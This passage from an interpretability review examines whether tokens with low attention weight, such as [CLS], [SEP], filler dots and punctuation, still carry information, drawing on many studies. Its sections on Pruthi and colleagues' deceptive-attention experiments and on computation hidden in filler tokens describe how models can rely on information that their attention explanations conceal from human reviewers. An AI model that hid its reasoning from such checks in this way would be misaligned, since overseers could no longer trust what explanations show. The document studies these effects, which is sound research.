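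In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested whether effective attention disregards special tokens in more than a few cases. They trained BERT on five language tasks and compared effective attention with standard attention on test data. They used a classifier from an earlier study to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes appear when many positions attend to the same token, usually a special one. The table shows how many maps had such stripes, alone or with a diagonal line.

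| Task | Ordinary attention | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 43.1% | 14.3% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 46.7% | 16.6% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 43.1% | 8.5% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 37.3% | 14.2% |

The stripes became much rarer in four of the five tasks, but some of the numbers may be unreliable. The ordinary-attention figures for RTE and QNLI are the same in four of five pattern categories, which may be a copying error. The MRPC inputs that Brunner and colleagues used averaged 58 tokens, below the threshold of 64. For inputs that short, the two kinds of attention can differ only if the matrices include padding or the value vectors are unusually redundant.

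Sun and Marasović also looked at how the [CLS] position distributes its attention in the final layer. With ordinary attention, [SEP] was among the two most attended kinds of token in every task except QNLI. With effective attention, it stayed in the top two only in the sentiment task, while nouns, pronouns and verbs gained weight. Punctuation also lost weight, but [CLS] received about as much effective attention as ordinary attention, both from itself and from other tokens.

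This conflicts with the single example from layer 4 and with the short contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues found for [CLS]. The reason is unclear because the studies differ in both their models and their measures. Kobayashi and colleagues measured pre-trained BERT, whereas Sun and Marasović first trained it further on tasks whose answers depend on [CLS]. Sun and Marasović also used effective attention, which doesn't track the length of a contribution. The evidence that [SEP] contributes little for its weight is consistent across these studies, but the evidence for [CLS] is mixed.

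A token that adds little to a head's output may still be useful to the model. In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) had BERT learn during pre-training which pairs of positions should be able to attend to each other. Pairs of neighbouring tokens came out as the most important, but pairs involving [CLS] or [SEP] were also important. One reason could be that these tokens give heads a place to put unneeded attention weight. But the method gives each pair one score for both directions of attention, so it can't show whether [CLS] matters because other tokens attend to it or because it attends to them.

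### What a token sends and what it holds

That difference of direction matters for [CLS] because the classifier reads its final vector directly, whether or not other tokens attend to it in the last layer. On an attention map with one row for each receiving position, the [CLS] row shows how much [CLS] attends to each token, and the [CLS] column shows how much each token attends to [CLS]. Only the weights in the row affect what the last layer adds to the vector the classifier reads.

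In earlier layers, the attention other tokens pay to [CLS] can indirectly affect what [CLS] contains, because those tokens can take information from it and pass it back later. But we still can't infer what [CLS] contains from low attention to it. The same caution applies to vision models in which attention to [CLS] falls in the deep layers, and to an experiment in which no token could attend to [CLS] at all.

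The row, by contrast, shows that [CLS] attends broadly in the last layer. Clark and colleagues found that its attention there had an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They connect this to one of BERT's two pre-training tasks, in which the model uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second passage follows the first.

Brunner and colleagues reached a compatible result using gradients to estimate how much each input token affects the vector at a given position. Tokens throughout the input affected the [CLS] vector, but the strongest effects came from those around the first [SEP], where the two sentences meet, especially the tokens immediately before and after it. This makes sense because BERT's training involved judging whether two passages belong together.

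Researchers who study BERT's classifications therefore often start from [CLS]'s row of attention weights. *Attention Flows* (2020), for example, begins with the final [CLS] vector and traces back through the layers to find which tokens it attended to. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes that this final vector has to hold whatever the classifier needs from the text. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the vector discards useful information encoded in other tokens and intermediate layers.

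[SEP] positions give over 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens, which seems to support the view that [SEP] holds little information only if the remaining attention, less than 10%, brings in very little from the words. Assuming so already treats low weight as evidence of a small contribution. The words may contribute more than their share of the weight, because [SEP]'s transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are high. Suppose a [SEP] position gives 92% of its attention to [SEP] tokens with vectors of length 1, and 8% to words with vectors of length 5. If the words' vectors point the same way, they contribute a length of 0.40 against 0.92 from the [SEP] tokens, or about 30% of the combined length from 8% of the weight.

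In a sentence pair that Brunner and colleagues examined, the vector at [SEP] picked up context, mostly from [CLS] and nearby tokens. This is only one example, and it doesn't show whether BERT later uses that context.

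## Can a model rely on a token it barely attends to?

In 2019, researchers began arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The debate was mostly about words with large weights, but several experiments also tested words with small ones. Most of the models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, often in both directions, and updates a vector at each step, so the vector at each position also reflects the surrounding words. In these models, a single attention layer computes a weighted sum of the vectors, and a classifier predicts the label from that sum.

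### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested such models on film reviews, news, medical records and question answering. It compared each word's attention weight with two measures of the word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word was left out. For film reviews, the rank correlation with attention was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. On the scale used, a correlation of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on roughly 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

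The correlation is weaker evidence against the low-weight inference than it seems. It counts every pair of words equally, and in a review of average length (179 words), most pairs consist of two words with small weights, whose order hardly matters. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, but reply that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other much better, although the same noise should affect them too. Even so, a weak correlation doesn't identify any word with a small weight and a large effect.

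Their next experiment is more relevant to low weights. They shuffled the weights at random among the words, left the word vectors unchanged and recomputed the prediction. For one negative review, in which the model had given a large weight to "waste", the median change in the predicted probability over 100 shuffles was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount.

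Shuffling attention weights usually moves a large weight to a position that had a small one. If the prediction stays the same, the vector at that position must favour the same label. Many positions with low weights therefore held information about the label, even though they contributed little to the original prediction. The main exception was the medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the label and shuffling changed the prediction a lot.

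Attention weights correlated more strongly with gradients in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation was about 0.65 for film reviews, and it was higher than the recurrent model's on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlation is lower in recurrent networks because the vector at a position can depend on every word in the text, while a heatmap shows the vector's weight as if it belonged to one word.

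### Removing the heaviest items first

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of trained text classifiers and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences rather than single words, they compared removing the sentence with the highest weight to removing another sentence at random. Depending on the dataset, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted label when removing the random one did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. In more than 84% of documents, neither removal changed the label.

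An item with a lower weight therefore seldom decided the outcome by itself, which supports the low-weight inference. But the item with the highest weight seldom did either, so Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight, heaviest first, until the label changed. In models that attend to hundreds of words, they often had to remove many words with small weights as well. They conclude that in many cases the heavily weighted words were not the real reason for the decision.

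The rescaling makes that conclusion less certain. Suppose the ten heaviest words in a document hold 0.95 of the attention weight. Removing them and rescaling multiplies every remaining weight by 20, so words that barely affected the original sum now make up all of it. If the predicted label stays the same, the remaining vectors contain enough information to produce that label, but they may not have produced it in the original run.

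Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could spread between words before the attention layer. When each word's vector could take in only two neighbours on either side, the label changed after far fewer removals than in the recurrent models. When words couldn't exchange any information, even fewer removals were needed, and attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. But in 10 of the 16 models where words could exchange information, removing items by gradient changed the label with fewer removals than removing them by weight in more than half of the documents.

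### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace changed the weights after training, separately for each text, and never showed that any model would produce them. A binary classifier also reduces a whole review to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "existence does not entail exclusivity," meaning that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

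They then checked whether the tasks needed attention. A classifier of news articles scored 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned weights, where 1 is perfect. Changing the weights in a task like that can't show much about attention. The difference was larger for diabetes records, where the classifier scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned weights.

To test whether learned attention weights carry information about the words themselves, Wiegreffe and Pinter, in "Attention is not not Explanation", trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed weights from different sources. One source, the "adversary" in the table, was a recurrent model they had trained to imitate the original model's predictions while using very different attention weights.

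| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary recurrent model's weights worked better than equal weights on all four datasets, and better than the weights the simple network learned itself. So in ordinary models, small weights tend to fall on words that reveal little on their own.

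By contrast, the adversary's weights lowered the simple network's score on long reviews to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights. The adversary itself did as well as the ordinary model on these reviews, scoring 0.905. A likely reason is that the adversary gives small weights to informative words and picks up their content at other positions. The simple network sees each word in isolation, so it can't recover that content elsewhere.

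Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention can offer a plausible account, but because of their adversaries, researchers should be cautious about treating it as the one faithful account. Such adversaries may not exist for every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

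### Decisive words with almost no attention

The difference between an adversary's weights and the original model's doesn't show that the adversary relies on any particular word with a small weight. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested for such reliance directly in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose tasks in which they knew which words mattered, and penalised models during training for attending to those words.

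In one task, the model decides whether a short biography describes a surgeon or another kind of physician, using data in which gender is a strong clue. In another, it identifies a person's gender from biographies that the researchers had labelled using the pronouns in them. In the sentiment task, they added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the entire review. In the last, the model predicts from a reference letter whether a university admitted the student, and the letters end with the student's rank and percentile.

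The table gives the results for BERT. The attention figures are the share of [CLS]'s last-layer attention that went to the decisive words, in the head where that share was largest.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Ordinary attention | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | under 0.0001% |
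| Sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2% | under 0.001% |
| Admission | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 28.9% | under 0.01% |

Accuracy stayed far above what models achieved without the decisive words, except in the occupation task, where the gap was only about two percentage points. The sentiment result is the clearest, because a model without the review can do no better than chance.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated three of the four tasks, with five runs of each. Without the gender words, their models were more accurate than the original ones, at 95.8% for occupation and 82.3% for gender. With the words present but almost unattended, accuracy was 97.2% and 99.9%, so the words still helped, though by less than in the original study. For sentiment, the original code again kept accuracy near 92%. With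 their own version of BERT, accuracy fell from about 91% to 86% under the stronger penalty, still far better than guessing.

People take low weights as a sign that a model ignores a word. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students biographies with the words highlighted according to a recurrent model's attention, and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although the penalised model was about as accurate and also relied on gender.

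### Where the information went

Pruthi and colleagues traced the information in two simpler models. One applies attention directly to separate word vectors, so a word can affect the prediction only through its own weight. In the gender task, the penalty cut the model's attention to the gender words from 99.2% to 0.8%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. The gender words' vectors had grown much longer during training, which offset their small weights. When the researchers set those weights to zero, accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

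This is a counterexample to the inference that a token with low attention weight carries little information. The model has only one attention layer, and its prediction depends entirely on the gender words, even though they receive less than 1% of that layer's attention weight.

In the recurrent model, by contrast, attention to the gender words fell below 0.000001% but their vectors did not get longer. The model still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly after the researchers set those weights to zero. Setting a position's weight to zero removes only the vector at that position, and the vectors at neighbouring positions already contained information about the gender words before the attention layer.

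Models trained to copy, reorder or translate sequences also got around the penalty. Some attended to positions one or two away from the correct word, and others put all their attention on the first position. The solution a model found depended on its random initialisation.

A model can't always stay accurate under the penalty. In the sentiment task, the model with separate word vectors fell from 70.7% to 48.4% under the stronger penalty, and the recurrent model from 76.9% to 61.0%. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that these models were too small, but Habacker and colleagues tried vectors up to four times as long and accuracy still dropped. They suggest it dropped because the penalty covered every word of the review, leaving the models no other clues.

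The researchers did not trace how the information moved through BERT, but their setup leaves one likely route. They blocked attention between the decisive words and all other words in every layer, so neighbouring words couldn't absorb the content. Longer vectors are also an implausible explanation, because the decisive words got less than 0.001% of the weight and would need vectors about 100,000 times as long as the others to contribute equally.

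[CLS], however, could attend to every word. Habacker and colleagues learned from the original researchers that the penalty and the measurements covered only the last of BERT's 12 layers. [CLS] could therefore attend to the decisive words in the first 11 layers and keep that information in its residual stream. The BERT result shows that a word can have almost no attention weight in the inspected layer and still determine the prediction, but not that BERT can use a word that gets almost no attention in any layer.

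In the same setup, Pruthi and colleagues prevented every token from attending to [CLS] in all 12 layers, to stop information from passing between the two groups of words. [CLS] therefore received exactly zero attention. The classifier still read its prediction from the final [CLS] vector and identified gender with 99.8% accuracy.

### How often does this happen in ordinary models?

The models in these experiments gave decisive words tiny weights because their training penalised larger ones, and ordinary training has no such penalty. Without it, the gender words received 99.2% of the attention in the model with separate word vectors, 96.8% in the recurrent model and 80.8% in BERT's last layer, averaged over heads, so anyone reading those weights would have identified the right words. The experiments show that a model can use a word despite giving it a low weight, but they can't show how often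 this happens.

The reference letters are a partial exception. In the ordinary BERT model, which was not trained to hide what it relied on, the rank and percentile received only 2.6% of the last layer's attention on average, although a model trained without them was 6.5 percentage points less accurate. But those tokens make up 1.6% of the text, so they got more than an equal share of attention, and one head gave them far more than the average.

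Low attention weights can also be nearly the same when a model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to use a certain word. Averaged over heads and layers, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The weight therefore didn't indicate whether the model would use the word, though this result doesn't show how much the word affected the output. More generally, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in current language models, raw attention weights are worse at predicting which tokens matter than measures that include the value vectors.

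Information also spreads between positions without any special training. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each input token influenced the vector at each position in ordinary BERT. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, where some other token had a larger effect at 30% of positions. Among the other tokens, close neighbours contributed more on average than distant ones. But a linear map could still identify a position's own token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time.

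Early attention carries much more from one position to the next when the model has to reassemble a word than when the tokens are separate words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) transplanted the output of layer-1 attention at the second of two tokens from one run to another. This moved the final position's vector in a late layer 50.8% of the way towards its value in the source run when the two tokens were pieces of a single word, but only 6.2% of the way when they were two separate words.

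For special tokens, gathering information this way matters more than vector length. A word like "she" is informative from the start, but a comma or separator can carry information about a particular text only after it receives that information from other positions.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that a comma takes in information from the answer before it in a model that writes a series of answers about an image. When the researchers stopped the last comma from attending to that answer, the model usually repeated the answer and continued correctly in only 27.4% of cases. It continued correctly in 96.9% of cases when they blocked this attention only in layers 0 to 24, and in the same share when they blocked it only in layers 20 to 35. Information from the answer can reach the comma in either the lower or the upper layers, so a weight of zero throughout the upper layers doesn't show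 that the comma lacks that information.

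## Do filler, punctuation and template tokens hold information that their weights understate?

A filler dot contains no information by itself about the question before it, so anything its vectors hold about that question must have come from other positions. This makes filler a cleaner test than punctuation, which has a grammatical role, or chat-template markers, which show whose turn it is.

Most studies of these tokens measured either their attention weights or what they hold, but a counterexample to the low-weight inference needs both.

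### Dots between a question and its answer

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open-weight language models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that need at least one intermediate step. They told the models to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and put a row of filler between the question and the answer slot. Five worked examples earlier in the prompt had the same layout.

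| Task | Example | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
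| Equations | Find 3*y* − 79 from a list of definitions | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| | | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The equations use random numbers and variables with nonsense names, so the model has to compute every intermediate value from the prompt and can't recall any of them from training. (Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version.)

Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet all helped by similar amounts. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less, by about 10 percentage points in one-fact addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help. We'd expect this if filler helps by holding information about the question, because under a causal mask it can't attend to a question that comes later.

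Filler doesn't always help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letter positions and nothing on addition. In two-fact addition, counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but it must also have turned many from right to wrong, since the net gain was small.

Smaller models can benefit from filler too. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted filler into multiple-choice and maths questions for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without training them to use it. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 points, and larger ones gained far less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about chance level for four options. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most helpful filler was a special token in the narrow sense, the end-of-sequence marker,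 which that model uses for padding. In most of the other models, performance fell severely with more than 64 padding tokens.

But higher accuracy doesn't show that the filler holds information. Extra tokens could help by changing how attention is distributed among the other tokens, or by making the prompt look more like text that tends to precede a correct answer. Jang and colleagues found that filler positions sometimes attend to the question or the answer options, but an attention map can't show whether the answer depends on information gathered at those positions.

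### How much attention the dots receive

Brauer and colleagues measured attention in DeepSeek V3 during one-fact addition. The position that produces the answer gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and worked examples, leaving about 20% for the question and the filler. The table shows how the model divides this remainder at layer 40, the layer where attention to the question peaks in prompts without filler.

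| Prompt | Attention to the question | Attention to all the dots | Average per dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 15.8% | none | none |
| 10 dots | 3–4% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 100 dots | 3–4% | 18% | 0.18% |

The last column is the total divided by the number of dots. Using ten times as many dots raised their combined share of attention by only five points, so the average weight per dot fell to about a seventh of its previous value. Yet the longer row of dots influences the answer more, according to the transplant experiments described below.

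A weight of 0.18% may not be small for a prompt of this length. If each of the five worked examples also contains 100 dots, the prompt has at least 600 tokens, and an equal split of attention would give each token at most 0.17%. The dots before the answer would then receive about as much attention as the average token, or more. The figures are also totals over a whole row and aggregates over many heads, so a few dots could have much larger weights in a few heads.

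The attention weight on the question is also misleading. The question's share of attention falls from 15.8% to less than 4% when the dots are present, though the correct answer depends on the question just as much as before. The dots attend to the question (5% to 12% of their attention in the middle layers) and to one another, and the answer position attends to the dots. Much of the information the answer position needs from the question can therefore reach it through the dots.

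### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer to list the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In two-fact addition with ten filler dots, the first atomic number appeared most clearly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

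They then subtracted the average over examples from these readings and pooled the results over all filler positions and the upper half of the layers. In one-fact addition, the number the model had to recall was among the top two number tokens in 84.8% of 3,239 correctly answered examples. In the equations, the value of *y* was in the top two in 82.1% of 1,824 examples, even though the prompt never gives that value as a number.

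A control shows that these readings are specific to each question. Brauer and colleagues gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it what number the first model had been working with. They did not give Sonnet the question or the answer. In one-fact addition with ten dots, Sonnet's first two guesses included the right number in 92.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% when it was given the list from a different question. The dots are the same in every prompt, so the difference must come from what the first model has added to their vectors.

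DeepSeek V3 might still not use this information when it produces the answer. To test that, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the keys and values at the filler positions from a run on one question (the donor) into a run on another (the target).

The one-fact addition test used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the roughly 129,000 tokens the model could output next. In 13% of pairs, the model gave the donor's answer. This rose to 22% when the model had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The target question was still in the prompt, which may be why the model didn't give the donor's answer more often.

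The equations gave a similar result. In 409 pairs that required the same arithmetic but had different values of *y*, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of pairs but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most changes were to some other answer. The transplant could have caused those changes simply by disrupting the model, but it is much harder to explain the donor's answer rising more than 200 ranks that way.

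The information is spread unevenly along the row. In two-fact addition with 50 dots (53 filler positions after tokenization), the first atomic number was readable at 12 positions. The table shows how far the donor's answer rose when Brauer and colleagues transplanted all the positions, only the readable ones, or only the others.

| Number that differs | All 53 positions | Readable positions only | Remaining positions only |
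|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 70 ranks | 65 ranks (12 positions) | 12 ranks (41 positions) |
| Second atomic number | 58 ranks | 49 ranks (16 positions) | 12 ranks (37 positions) |

The published attention figures cover whole segments of the prompt, so they don't show whether the 12 readable dots received more attention than the other dots. If those 12 did, their attention weights would have distinguished them from the rest, even though each weight was small.

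In a long row of dots, each dot has a tiny weight, but the row as a whole gets a substantial share of the attention and contains information specific to the question. It would therefore be a mistake to discard the whole row because each weight in it is negligible. The experiments don't settle whether a single dot with a low weight holds little information. They moved groups of positions, and each number seems to be distributed over several dots, so replacing one dot out of 100 might change very little.

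The attention and transplant results come from one model, compressed to four bits per weight, and from tasks that Brauer and colleagues chose because the intermediate value is easy to name. These results show that a model can store information in filler without special training, but not how often it does so in ordinary text, where long rows of dots are rare.

### What periods and commas contain

The attention weights on punctuation are often not low. *SepLLM* (2024) reports that commas, periods and other separators receive higher attention scores than nouns and verbs, and suggests that each separator may compress the segment of text before it. It then trains models in which distant text is visible only through its separators. Those models have to store information in separators, so their performance doesn't show whether ordinary models do the same.

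There is a plausible reason to think these tokens hold more information than their attention weights suggest. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), frequent words and words with vague meanings carry little information at first, so they need to absorb more from their context before they can contribute much to the output. A comma's vector has more room for context than a noun's, which has to represent the noun. This is a hypothesis about words in general, and testing it for punctuation requires measuring directly what punctuation vectors contain.

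In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a token's vectors hold about the preceding text. They combined the token's vectors from every layer into a single vector and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the text from it. A better reconstruction means that the vectors hold more of that information. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

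This is good evidence that punctuation contains information about the text before it. But, as with probes, the original model may never use what a trained decoder can recover. The measurement also doesn't include attention weights, so it can't show whether the most informative commas received little attention.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the", "and" and "in") from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

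| Model | MMLU, full text | MMLU, no punctuation | MMLU, no stop words | BABILong, full text | BABILong, no punctuation | BABILong, no stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

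Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU and three to five on BABILong. Accuracy also fell when GPT-4o removed only the tokens it classified as unnecessary for the meaning, by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong.

Razzhigaev and colleagues take these losses as a sign that models store context in punctuation and function words, but there are other explanations. Deleting a comma removes the comma's own meaning as well as whatever the model would have stored there, and it leaves a sentence unlike most training data.

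A separator can also help a model by changing where attention goes, even if the separator's vector holds no information about the text. *SepSeq* (2026) inserted separators into long sequences of numbers and found that they act as attention sinks, which reduces attention from later tokens to earlier segments.

### Zeroing and swapping punctuation

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) altered the model's vectors and left the text unchanged. They first trained three small models (GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model) on short logic puzzles. A typical puzzle gives the facts that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, and the model has to label the statement "Harry is round" as true, false or unknown.

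One test zeroed the vectors at all periods and question marks after a given layer. If accuracy collapsed, punctuation was necessary at that layer. The other test zeroed the vectors at all the remaining tokens, and if accuracy stayed high, punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. In three of Gemma's layers, it was sufficient but not necessary.

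GPT-2's result is less striking because much of it comes from the question mark. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. It is the last token in the example puzzles, and GPT-style classifiers usually read their label from the last position. If this one did too, the answer had to end up in that position whatever token was there, and the result doesn't show that the model stores context in punctuation for other positions to use. Periods are a better test. They were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and sufficient on their own in layer 7.

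Zeroing most of a prompt also has side effects. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when the question mark was the only token left. Accuracy gradually fell as Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other tokens while keeping the periods at zero, even though more information shouldn't make the model worse at the task. They attribute the drop to the restored tokens diluting the question mark, which would fit with attention weights having to sum to 1. If so, the sufficiency test partly measures the effect of removing competing tokens.

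They also replaced the vector at the first period with the corresponding one from another puzzle, then asked about the first sentence of that other puzzle. In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched the other puzzle about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at the layers before and after. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was small at every layer in Gemma.

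The swap is the strongest evidence here that a period can hold the content of its sentence, because it replaces one meaningful vector with another. But the effect was brief, and one of the three models, Gemma, didn't show it. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma has a longer context window or because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. They didn't measure attention weights, so the weights on these periods might have been high.

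### Do the weights on punctuation say too much or too little?

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention weights and found that they overstate what distant punctuation contributes. The data cover all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B processing passages from novels. Commas, articles and newlines at least 65 tokens back received 17.3% of the attention that didn't go to sinks, compared with 18.4% for content words at the same distance.

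Oskin tested what this attention is useful for by turning groups of heads into a simple rule that finds the place the heads attend to and predicts the word that followed the current word there. The rule's score is how much it improves a basic word-based forecast of the model's own predictions.

| How the rule chooses an earlier place | Improvement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 16 heads that read distant content words | 1.56 to 1.60 |
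| Latest occurrence of the current word, ignoring attention | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Random occurrence of the current word, ignoring attention | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| 16 heads with the most attention on distant commas, articles and newlines | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Attention to distant function tokens was less useful than picking an earlier occurrence at random. Oskin concludes that these tokens behave like sinks, holding attention that has no other use. But the rule can only detect copying. If a comma held a summary of its clause, the summary wouldn't improve the score, because there would be no word next to the comma to copy. Oskin also didn't ablate any heads, so the model may depend on these tokens in a way the rule misses.

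A token can get a high learned importance score without holding any information about the input. *What Layers When* (2025) added gates to language models that let individual tokens skip parts of the computation. The gates gave high importance scores to punctuation and the beginning-of-sequence token in every layer. Under a causal mask, the beginning-of-sequence token holds no input-specific information, so the high scores for punctuation don't show that punctuation holds any.

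To increase the weights, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a fixed bonus to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark in every layer and head of four models. With the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by between 16% and 24%. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

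The extra attention had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it helped at short distances and hurt at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to five points. Both Llama results come from only two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call the Llama-3.2-3B result preliminary. They confirmed that attention rose only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

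The rise in attention is also surprisingly small. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by *e*², or about 7.4. If nothing else changes in the head, a rise of only about 20% would require function tokens to already hold about 80% of the attention, which seems unlikely. The intervention may therefore have been weaker than its design suggests.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens are useful because of the computation in their hidden states, and that the amount of attention other tokens pay them is not what matters. That can't be literally true for information that a later position needs, because later tokens have to attend to a comma to get what its vector contains. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that these models don't benefit from giving function tokens more attention than they learned to give them during training.

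In another experiment, they replaced function tokens with newlines and measured how much the probability of a later word fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words. The table shows the number of tested distances at which replacing function tokens lowered the probability more than replacing content words did.

| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
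| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |

Replacing punctuation lowered the probability of the later word by 0.009 to 0.026 on average, but replacing content words nearly always lowered it at least as much. This is only weak evidence against a special role for punctuation, because a newline also marks a boundary and may serve some of the same function as a comma, and because estimates varied by up to a factor of two between runs with identical settings.

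Adding commas gave a more favourable result. In GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. In Llama-3.2-3B, commas moved the correct word thousands of places up the model's ranking. But the random words went into random positions, where they could break up a phrase, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

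The same paper claims more broadly that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but its main comparison doesn't support this. Between distances of five and 80 tokens, attention fell by about 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. OPT-1.3B, whose attention fell less, also retrieved the right name more often, in 84% of trials compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

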